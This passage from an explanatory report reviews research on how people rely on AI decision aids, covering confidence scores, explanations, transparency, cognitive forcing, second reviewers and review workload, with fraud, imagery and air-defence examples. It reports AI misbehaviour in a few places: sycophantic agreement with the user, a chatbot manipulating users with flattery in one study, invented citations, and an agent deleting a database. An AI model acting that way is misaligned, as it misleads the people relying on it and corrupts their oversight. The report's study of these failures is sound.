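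People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants said that time pressure, a narrow view of their job, and the difficulty of improving an answer on an unfamiliar subject discouraged them from checking. Many said they spent less effort producing material and more verifying it and fitting it into their work.

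The main limit of this evidence is that it is all self-reported. Nobody observed the participants at work or tested whether the AI's answers were right. Self-reports can be wrong. Pilots in earlier experiments sincerely remembered cues that had never appeared, and METR's developers misjudged how their speed had changed. The survey also cannot show whether confidence makes people check less, or whether people who rarely check seldom discover errors and so stay confident.

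Thinking less is sometimes reasonable, such as when a model corrects a comma. Lee and colleagues point out that a person can also think hard about an answer and then use it unedited. The survey asked only about tasks for which people had used AI, so it contains no cases in which they decided against using it.

### Tools that people leave unused

At the company He and colleagues studied, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used either of the two AI tools whose logs the researchers had. Thirty-six of them had still submitted changes that the company labelled as AI-written, presumably using another tool. The other 77, about 14 per cent of the 564, had no recorded use of AI, even though the tools were free to them and the target applied to everyone.

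The study did not record their reasons, some of which may have been good. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in old and complicated projects. A developer who maintains the company's oldest code may therefore be right not to use the tool.

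Lack of time to learn is another likely reason. He and colleagues describe interviews by Miller and others, who found that orders to use AI can be counterproductive when managers raise expectations without giving people time to build the skill. This fits the company's data, in which adoption raised output by only about 12 per cent at first and doubled it after about nine months of use. A developer who gives up after a fortnight may have judged the tool's early effect accurately but missed most of the benefit.

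Some employers have made AI tools compulsory. He and colleagues note that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt them. This will certainly raise usage, but if people open the tools to keep their jobs, managers can no longer learn from the usage figures where the tools fail to help.

People who use agents every day may also under-use them. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could work more independently than users let them. Half of Claude Code's work steps lasted less than about 45 seconds, while METR had estimated that one Claude model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But the first figure measures the agent's running time and the second measures human working time, and an agent may finish a long human task quickly. METR's estimate was also for a 50 per cent success rate, so developers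 who won't leave an agent alone with such tasks are not obviously too cautious.

### How this differs from military work

The largest difference between software and military work is how easily mistakes can be reversed. Software teams keep earlier versions of their code and can often undo a bad change within minutes, so it can be sensible to approve low-risk changes quickly and rely on tests and later repairs to deal with mistakes. The crew of a Patriot battery cannot undo a missile hit. But some office mistakes are also permanent, such as when an agent deletes a customer database that has no backup or publishes a company's secrets, and some military work, such as an analyst's draft of a routine summary, can be corrected the next day.

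The stakes also change what counts as caution. A company with an idle coding tool usually loses some time. People can die if nobody acts on a correct missile warning, so a military operator can't assume that rejecting the machine's advice is the safe choice. Office work can have a similar problem, as when the fraud reviewer dismisses a true flag and a customer loses her savings, but money can repair the loss more often than in military work.

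Feedback on an error depends partly on whether someone gains by exposing it or by hiding it. Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents gained by exposing its mistakes, so the firm heard about them within days. An enemy who discovers that a classifier misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting gains by keeping quiet and using more of it. Intruders in a computer network also gain by staying hidden. In this respect, a security analyst's position is closer to an image analyst's than to a software developer's, because a developer's faulty code may fail a test within hours.

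## What to show the operator: confidence, explanations and tone

An organisation can decide what a decision aid shows its operators, though it often cannot give them faster feedback on their errors. It can add a confidence score, a reason or a link to the evidence, and with a language model it can also choose the tone. Any of these can lead people to accept more advice. A good display raises acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice, and many attempts fail to do this. Among the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

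### Confidence scores

Designers add confidence scores so that operators know when to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The best choice depended on each vehicle's arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Software called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Highly confident advice was right 90 per cent of the time and somewhat confident advice 60 per cent, as the students had learned in training.

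The confidence marks changed how willing students were to accept advice, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong or improve their decisions overall. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students accepted 87 per cent of right advice and rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice. When it was highly confident, they accepted more of the right advice (91 per cent) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64 per cent).

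The students could also have used the marks better. On high-confidence missions they chose correctly about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 90 per cent they would have reached by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

A confidence score should change an operator's decision only if it moves the probability that the advice is right past the threshold for accepting it. Suppose she has no other evidence, and wrongly accepting advice is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. She should then accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong, whether the score is 60 or 90 per cent. If wrongly accepting advice does three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and she should accept the advice at 90 per cent but reject it at 60.

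This may explain why pilots benefited from a similar display in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Their system gave advice about ice on the aircraft, which was right 89 per cent of the time when the system's confidence was high and 25 per cent when its confidence was low. Pilots who saw the current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

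Confidence marks may also help more when people are busy. In some experiments where participants were doing a second task at the same time, graded alarms, which separate "potentially too high" from "too high", worked better than simple ones. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision.

### Scores that people misread, and scores that are wrong

People can interpret the same confidence score differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. A label such as "of the last 100 answers with this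 mark, 85 were right" would be less ambiguous.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sun. Most people also saw a mark of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

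High marks raised the average rating of accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and correct answers raised it by about the same amount. The two effects did not measurably depend on each other, so a wrong answer with a high mark should look about as accurate as a correct answer with a low mark. Both effects were small, and participants rated answers without having to act on them, so the experiment does not show how much such marks would change decisions at work.

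Badly calibrated scores do more damage when people use them to decide what to check. Suppose the image analyst checks only the boxes that his classifier scores below 80 per cent. If it scores 200 boxes at 90 per cent and only 140 are right, he accepts 60 false boxes when he expected 20. He might have done better with no scores, because he would have spread his checks over all the boxes. If the scores are too low, he wastes hours checking good boxes.

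Confident errors may also reduce later trust in a system. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, trust fell by 1.4 points after a wrong answer and rose by less than half a point after a right one. The average change in trust was also more negative among people who had seen a high mark than among those who had seen a low one.

### Hedges and highlighted passages

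A language model's answer can also include uncertainty in words, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but". Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such phrases affected trust and reliance, but the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. People differ widely in how they interpret "very confident".

A more basic problem, which *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found, is that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers. An operator who has seen a model hedge now and then may assume that an answer without a hedge is safe to rely on. As with overconfident scores, an organisation can reduce this risk by showing operators the model's measured accuracy on each kind of question, however confident the model's wording is.

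Some designers highlight individual passages because a hedge on a whole answer does not show which part is doubtful. Warren and colleagues summarise mixed results. In one study, highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. In another, highlighting based on factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust. In a third, programmers finished their tasks faster when the code they would probably need to edit was highlighted. The results may differ partly because a programmer can often see at once whether a highlighted line needs changing, whereas someone reading a highlighted fact may have to look it up.

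### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are supposed to help an operator notice when a system has reached its answer for a bad reason. Feature-based explanations point to the parts of a case that influenced the output, such as words in a text. Example-based ones show similar cases, and contrastive ones give the reasons for both the system's choice and an alternative.

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI usually had this advantage in the early experiments that seemed to show explanations improved decisions. In one of those experiments, people predicting nutrition were right 46 per cent of the time alone and 74 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time.

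They therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered the law school exam questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

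Suppose, for example, that a beer review opens with praise and ends in disappointment. An AI that wrongly classes it as positive will highlight the praise. The highlighting accurately shows what influenced the AI, but a hurried reader may stop there and miss the ending. In a pilot test, highlighting the words for both verdicts in different colours seemed to reduce this problem, although people did better overall when they saw only the words for the AI's verdict. The researchers then tried an adaptive version, which showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. It moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

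Example-based explanations had a similar drawback in the 2024 experiment described earlier. They helped people adopt correct advice but made them more likely to give up their own correct answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues replied that explanations do help when they make the AI's answers easier to check. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each mistake takes the fraud reviewer an hour to put right. A check that always finds the mistake then saves her an average of three minutes per recommendation, so it is worth doing if it takes 30 seconds but not if it takes five minutes. The explanation "unusual spending pattern" leaves her with the five-minute check, because she still has to find the customer's history. Showing the last ten payments beside the new one might reduce it to 30 seconds. By this argument, highlighting the reviews didn't help because people still had to read the whole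 text to find the AI's mistakes.

### Links to sources

Source links should make answers easier to check, and many chatbots now provide them. Warren and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, people who had sources were more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources got better at judging when they could rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. But in other studies, people often left the links unopened.

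A link can therefore raise an operator's confidence even if the operator never checks it. The linked page may not support the answer, or may not exist, as Sullivan & Cromwell found with its citations. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, source icons beneath an answer produced more initial trust than a percentage did, although participants saw only a screenshot and could not click the icons.

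Showing the relevant passage beside the claim works better than putting it behind a link. In a fact-checking study that Warren and colleagues cite, people engaged more with evidence that they could open inside the page. Such a display could have shown the special operations analyst who asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo the line from the manifest next to the claim about nuclear components. The analyst would still have needed to know what the components were for, but wouldn't have had to search for the evidence.

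### Showing the working in a military display

Studies of displays for uninhabited vehicles provide some of the clearest evidence that showing a system's reasoning can help. In this research, "transparency" means information about how the automation reached its advice and the outcome it predicts if the operator follows it.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), researchers at the University of Western Australia varied transparency and feedback about trust. Participants accepted or rejected advice about uninhabited-vehicle missions. If their trust did not match the system's performance, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency helped participants use the advice more accurately and decide faster, and it lowered their perceived workload. The message did not improve accuracy or make transparency more useful.

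In the vehicle experiment with 131 students, transparency helped because students could find the Recommender's errors without redoing the whole calculation. With low transparency, they saw how the Recommender weighted time, discoverability and fuel. With high transparency, they also saw a bar chart for each of these, with a symbol for every condition included in the calculation and the number added or subtracted for it. If the Recommender had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so students could find the error by comparing the two.

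*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* gives these results for the students who saw no confidence marks:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c; negative means a leaning towards acceptance) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

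In a block of 100 missions, with 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones, these students made nearly five more correct decisions when transparency was high. Almost all of the gain came from accepting more of the right recommendations. They still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones.

Participants became better at telling good advice from wrong advice, but they also became more inclined to accept advice in general. That inclination alone does not explain the result, because it would have led them to accept more wrong advice too. Under the standard signal detection model, the same improvement without the added inclination to accept would have led them to reject about six percentage points more of the wrong advice. They could have used the display to catch more errors, but they seem to have used it mainly to confirm good advice.

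*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when it combined six of the team's experiments. High transparency made people more likely to accept right advice, but no more likely to reject wrong advice. The researchers also let participants choose the level of transparency for each mission, hoping they would read information more carefully if they had asked for it. Participants chose high transparency on only 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy.

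One possible remedy is to show the analysis without recommending a vehicle. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. The students were better at noticing errors in the displayed information when the system made no recommendation. But they chose the right vehicle more often when it made one, and the additional information significantly improved their choices only alongside a recommendation. Withholding advice may therefore suit an organisation that needs people to find faults in the data, but it can make their decisions worse.

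Research from other fields broadly supports transparency. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a large benefit to accuracy, a medium benefit to speed and greater dependence on the automation. The Western Australian participants were mostly students with a single task, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies of experts in navigation, nuclear plant control and other fields have generally favoured transparency too. However, Tatasciore and colleagues write that transparency does not seem to prevent the harm done by competing tasks or severe time limits, which are common in military work.

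### When reliability keeps changing

The failed message in the first Western Australian study, like the word "Verify" in Skitka's cockpit experiments, told people to check without showing them where to look. But such prompts may not always fail. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites work in which cues helped people whose trust was too high or too low to adjust it faster.

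Marusich and colleagues argue that accurate, current confidence displays could help operators adjust their trust on battlefields and in other settings where a system's reliability can change quickly. They also want separate information about different kinds of uncertainty, because a single score doesn't show what has gone wrong. A vehicle classifier might show 60 per cent confidence because haze has blurred the image, or because its training images contained few vehicles of that type. The analyst can wait for a clearer picture in the first case, but in the second he may need a colleague who knows the vehicle. Marusich and colleagues have not tested this design, but earlier vehicle experiments found some benefit from naming the source of doubt, such as uncertainty about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

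### Fluency, warmth and agreement

A language model's style can change how much people trust it even when its answers are no more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues list several features that can have this effect, including assertive phrasing, expressions of empathy, follow-up questions and a neat, expert-looking structure. A language model's invented facts can also read as fluently as its true ones, whereas in older software an invented fact might have appeared beside obvious signs of a fault.

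The houseplant and physics answers show that polished wording gives readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The right and wrong versions had nearly the same layout and tone. A randomly chosen person who rated a right answer would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated a wrong one only about 55 per cent of the time (counting ties as half). Many participants probably didn't know enough to spot the errors. The experiment also had no clumsily written answers for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the trust came from the polish.

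The evidence on warmth is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who become attached to a model may rely on it more, including for practical tasks, but they treat this as a question for future research. A 2024 paper by Carter, Loft and Visser, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite, concluded that meaningful communication helps people calibrate their trust in automation, while superficial human-like features do not. For example, telling a reviewer which records a payment-scoring system could not read would be meaningful, whereas giving the system a name and a friendly voice would be superficial.

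Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the earlier 200-image example, when the analyst and the classifier independently gave the same answer, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the analyst instead gives his opinion to a chatbot that repeats it in half of the cases and otherwise answers independently, as accurately as the classifier. When they agree, the answer is right only about 78 per cent of the time. If the chatbot always repeats his opinion, their agreement adds no evidence and the figure falls to 70 per cent, his own accuracy.

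All three kinds of agreement look the same to the analyst. An organisation can test whether a model is swayed by the operator's opinion by giving it the same cases with a right opinion, a wrong opinion and no opinion, then counting how often its answer changes. If the model often adopts the wrong opinion, the software can withhold the operator's view from it.

### One alert, written two ways

The fraud reviewer's screen can bring these choices together. In this invented example, a customer has sent £1,840 to someone she has never paid before. One version of the alert encourages the reviewer to accept the flag:

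> **Fraud detected!** I'm 96% sure this payment is fraudulent. I've compared it with 340 warning signs, so you don't have to. Shall I block it and keep your customer safe?

The other version helps her decide whether the flag is right:

> **Check this payment: £1,840 to a new payee.** About 1 in 12 flags turns out to be fraud.
> **For fraud:** first login from a new phone at 09:12; payment at 09:20.
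> **Against fraud:** the customer registered a new phone at a branch on Monday, with her passport.
> **Not checked:** whether it is the same phone. [Compare the two device numbers]

The first alert gives a score that may be badly calibrated and mentions 340 signs that nobody could check. It also implies that blocking is the safe choice, although blocking would harm an honest customer. The second gives the measured rate for all flags, includes evidence against fraud and offers a check that takes a few seconds. But it is longer, and at the end of a busy shift the reviewer might read only the first line. That line therefore has to contain a request for a check instead of a claim of fraud.

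Only a test with real reviewers can show whether the second version is better. Suppose the bank tries both on 1,200 past flags, of which 100 were frauds. With the first version, reviewers block 95 of the frauds and 660 honest payments. With the second, they block 92 frauds and 220 honest payments. The bank has to decide whether letting through 440 more honest payments is worth missing three more frauds. A manager who looked only at how often reviewers followed the flags would see 63 per cent for the first version and 26 per cent for the second, and would probably choose the first.

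## How to arrange the decision: order, checks and workload

Even when an alert is well written, the bank has to decide whether the fraud reviewer sees it before or after she forms her own view. It also has to decide who else looks at the payment, which payments get a proper check, and how much time she has for each check.

### When the advice appears

Operators can see the AI's advice immediately, only on request, or only after giving their own answer. Showing it immediately is quickest, but operators then see an answer before they have thought about the problem. The other two arrangements are forms of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes operators think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" make doctors pause and question their first impressions.

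*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Participants saw its suggestion immediately in two versions of the task. In the three forcing versions, they had to click to see it, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

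| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people without AI still did much better. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72 to 67 per cent. This rough estimate suggests that people also rejected some good advice. The three versions of forcing (answering first, a click or a wait) did not differ significantly, so these results give no reason to prefer answering first.

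Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people liked the most effective designs least. They based this on a correlation in which people did worse, when the AI was wrong, with the versions they trusted and preferred more. Part of that correlation may be due to people who trusted the AI following its mistakes. Average ratings of trust and preference were not significantly lower with forcing, though people found it more complex. Some resistance to forcing is still likely. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

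People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers, meaning both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. The two groups gained almost equally on picking the right ingredient alone, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The people who enjoyed demanding thought were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing versions less than immediate advice.

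### Later tests of forcing

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation so that they would engage with the problem. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

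*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a less encouraging test, in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative techniques such as flattery. People without any protection followed the chatbot's steer 72 per cent of the time. A warning they could dismiss cut this to 54 per cent. With a warning that required a written reply, the rate was 63 per cent, which was not reliably different from either figure. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the forced reply did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The software accepted any reply, so a participant could type one letter and carry on.

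One possible reason for the difference is that extra thought helps only people who have relevant information to consider. In the meal experiment, anyone who looked at the photograph again could see that the AI had overlooked an ingredient. In the chatbot experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they could do so with a click. Those who had not noticed the manipulation may have gained little from having to write about it.

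Answering first may also lead operators to take the AI's agreement as proof that they are right and disagreement as an error by the AI. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. Answering first could therefore be the wrong remedy for Operator B, the analyst who rejected half of the advice that would have corrected him. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed people the advice immediately, which is too few to settle the question.

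Some professions still have good reason to fix the order. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that mental health experts who assess people for the courts need structured, external procedures, because knowing about one's biases is not enough to overcome them. It recommends a form of sequential unmasking, in which experts record their view of the core evidence before they see information that could sway them. For operators with hundreds of cases a day, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share where it is likely to improve the decision.

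### Second opinions

Another way to catch errors is to ask a second person or a second model. This helps less when the second makes mistakes on the same cases as the first.

Suppose the vehicle classifier draws 100 false boxes, and the image analyst catches 70 of them and misses 30. If an equally good colleague who makes unrelated mistakes checks the same boxes, she catches 70 per cent of those 30, and only nine get through. But suppose 20 of the false boxes contain farm machinery that looks exactly like a military vehicle from above. Both analysts miss all 20, and each misses ten of the other 80. The colleague then catches only about nine of the analyst's 30 misses, so about 21 false boxes get through instead of nine.

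A less skilled reviewer with different evidence could do better. Someone with radar data who catches only half of the false boxes, but is as likely to catch the farm machinery as anything else, would miss 15. It also helps if the second reviewer answers before seeing the first answer, which could sway them.

A second model used as a check may repeat the first one's errors, because it may have learned from much the same data. An organisation can measure this overlap by running both models on cases with known answers. If each model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same case about 1 per cent of the time. If both are wrong on 6 per cent of cases, the second model is repeating most of the first one's errors, and their agreement should not reassure anyone. Disagreement between them can still signal that a person should look at the case.

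### Systems that choose when to advise

A decision aid can abstain from advising when its advice is likely to be poor. It can also defer, deciding some cases itself and passing others to a person. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed a method for deferring in which the model uses the person's accuracy and biases to learn which cases to pass on.

When an AI abstains from advising on some decisions, people may treat its other advice differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, abstention raised acceptance of that advice from 38 to 53 per cent. Among the others, acceptance fell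 from 73 to 68 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to reduced mental burden, because confident people no longer had to weigh every recommendation against their own view. Another possible cause is that participants valued the advice more because they had read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, although it actually abstained at random. All the advice was sound, so the experiment did not test whether experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

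Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a method that marks each opinion as one to trust or not. A bandit is an algorithm that learns which option pays best by trying options and observing the rewards, like a gambler with a row of slot machines. A contextual bandit also takes into account the circumstances of each choice. For the fraud reviewer, the method would work as follows:

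1. The program collects the facts about the payment, the reviewer's opinion, the system's opinion and her provisional decision.
2. It uses past cases to estimate how well each possible answer, "block" or "release", would turn out.
3. It takes the answer with the highest score as its estimate of the best one.
4. It marks any opinion that matches this answer as one to trust, and any other as one to distrust.
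5. When the outcome is known, it awards a reward for a right answer and updates its estimates.

Henrique and Santos tried three algorithms for the scoring. In one of them, LinUCB, the score for an answer *a* is

score(*a*) = θₐ·x + √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the case, θₐ holds the weights learned for answer a, and Aₐ summarises the earlier cases in which the algorithm chose that answer. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus that is large when the algorithm has chosen that answer in few similar cases. Suppose "block" has a predicted reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, while "release" has 0.60 and 0.20. The algorithm picks "release", with 0.80 against 0.75, partly because that choice would provide more information. A bank might accept this on small payments, but an army could hardly justify a strike chosen partly to gather information.

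Henrique and Santos tested the method on recorded decisions from three earlier experiments, which they replayed 100 times in random order. In one, 1,169 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In another, 1,096 people estimated the risk that a released defendant would violate the terms of release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths from 504 colonoscopy videos. The table shows the reward earned as a share of the maximum and includes one condition from each of the first two experiments.

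| | People with AI | AI alone | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating | 64% | 70% | 94% | 40% |
| Release risk | 58% | 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Colonoscopy | 69% | 73% | 91% | 51% |

Henrique and Santos put the improvement at 10 to 38 per cent. But a different algorithm was best in each comparison, and the worst one always did less well than people with ordinary AI advice. An organisation would therefore have to test the algorithms on its own past cases before choosing one. The colonoscopy result may also be overstated. The data contain 8,619 diagnoses of 504 growths, so the algorithm may have processed each growth about 17 times and learned from the earlier answers, which it could not do with a new patient.

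No operator has yet used the method in live work, so people might ignore its marks or follow them without checking. The method also needs prompt and accurate information about how each case turned out. A bank can get this for disputed payments, but the image analyst can rarely get it for distant trucks.

### How many alerts a person can check

Suppose the fraud system proposes a decision on each of 300 alerts in an eight-hour shift. The reviewer has 96 seconds for each. If a real check, such as reading the customer's history and phoning the customer, takes four minutes, checking all 300 would take 20 hours. In one shift, the reviewer can check 120 alerts and has to accept the system's decision on the other 180 without checking them. If she first spends 20 seconds on every alert to choose which to check, she has time for only 95 checks.

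She therefore needs a rule for choosing. A check pays when

chance of error × cost of the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose the system's decision has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, an error costs £2,000, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, and each check costs £40 in staff time and delay. The expected saving is 0.05 × £2,000 × 0.80, or £80, which is twice the cost of the check. If the chance of error falls below 2.5 per cent, the same check costs more than it saves.

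The expected saving from a check depends on the chance that it finds the error, which is easy to forget. If the reviewer only rereads the alert, and spots one error in five that way, the expected saving is £20. She would do better to skip that check and spend the time on a proper one elsewhere.

When she doesn't have time for every check worth making, she should start with those expected to save the most money per minute. A two-minute check expected to save £60 comes before a four-minute check expected to save £80. Estimates of the chance of error should come from the bank's own tests of each kind of alert, or from confidence scores if these are calibrated. She should also check a few of the remaining alerts at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if the system got worse at them.

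The rule is harder to apply when an error could kill someone, as with the target lists that are too long for their reviewers to check properly. If commanders decide that every target needs a real check, they will have to find more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

### Why a senior sign-off can fail

Organisations often respond to AI errors by requiring a more senior person to approve the result. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions reports that Amazon does this for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level software engineers. But adding an approver also changes how everyone else works.

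Suppose an engineer working alone catches 80 of 100 faults. A senior colleague who finds half of the other 20 raises the total to 90. But the engineer may check less carefully, knowing that someone else will look, and catch only 60. The senior colleague may assume that the engineer tested everything and find only 12 of the remaining 40. Together they would then catch 72, fewer than the 80 the engineer caught alone. Sullivan & Cromwell's two rounds of review may have failed in this way.

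Errors are also rare by the time they reach the senior person. If one change in 200 has a serious fault and she approves 20 a day, she meets a fault about once a fortnight. If she approved everything unread, she would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. After a long run of sound changes she comes to expect another, as the testers who approved a dangerous command may have done. If a careful review takes half an hour, 20 reviews take ten hours, and colleagues will complain about the delay every day.

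Seniority offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment, researchers first made the supposed AI credible with ten correct suggestions in a row. Its wrong suggestions then often misled even the most experienced radiologists.

If the reviewer cannot realistically catch the faults, her signature mainly determines who is blamed for them. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A sign-off is more likely to help if it covers only the changes that the checking rule selects, and if the senior reviewer answers a question nobody else has answered, such as whether the team could undo the change.

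### Friction when seconds matter

The argument for friction is strongest when the operator can see the error by looking, and when a wrong decision does far more harm than a slow one. But delay takes time away from real checks. A 30-second wait on each of 300 alerts adds up to two and a half hours, which would leave the fraud reviewer time for 82 four-minute checks instead of 120. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and links it to alert fatigue among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce performance.

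In emergencies, people may not wait for advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for urgent medical decisions made against a countdown clock, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. Late advice did little harm, but it helped much less than it could have. When the recommendation was correct, participants gave 132 correct answers, but they had chosen 88 of these before it appeared and reached only 15 by changing a wrong answer. When the recommendation was wrong, only three of 70 answers changed after it appeared.

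Where seconds matter, the benefit of a check has to outweigh the harm done by waiting. Suppose an air-defence system reports 100 missiles, five of which are actually friendly aircraft. A 20-second check identifies four of the five, but it raises the chance that a real missile gets through by ten percentage points, so between nine and ten more missiles get through. The check is worth making only if losing an aircraft and its crew is at least 2.4 times as bad as a missile strike. Now suppose that few enemy missiles are left, and 50 of the 100 tracks are friendly. The same check saves 40 aircraft and lets five more missiles through. A crew with a minute to decide has no time for this calculation and can only follow its procedure, but commanders can do it before a battle and change the procedure as the threat changes.

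## Training, gradual introduction and recovery after failure

A forced pause helps only operators who know what to look for, so organisations also have to train them. What people know about AI seems to affect how they use its advice, but those who know a little may rely on it more than those who know nothing. A general course on AI, where many would begin, could therefore increase reliance.

### Knowing a little about AI

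Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they answered, received advice from a supposed teammate and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The experimenters also randomized whether the advice was right.

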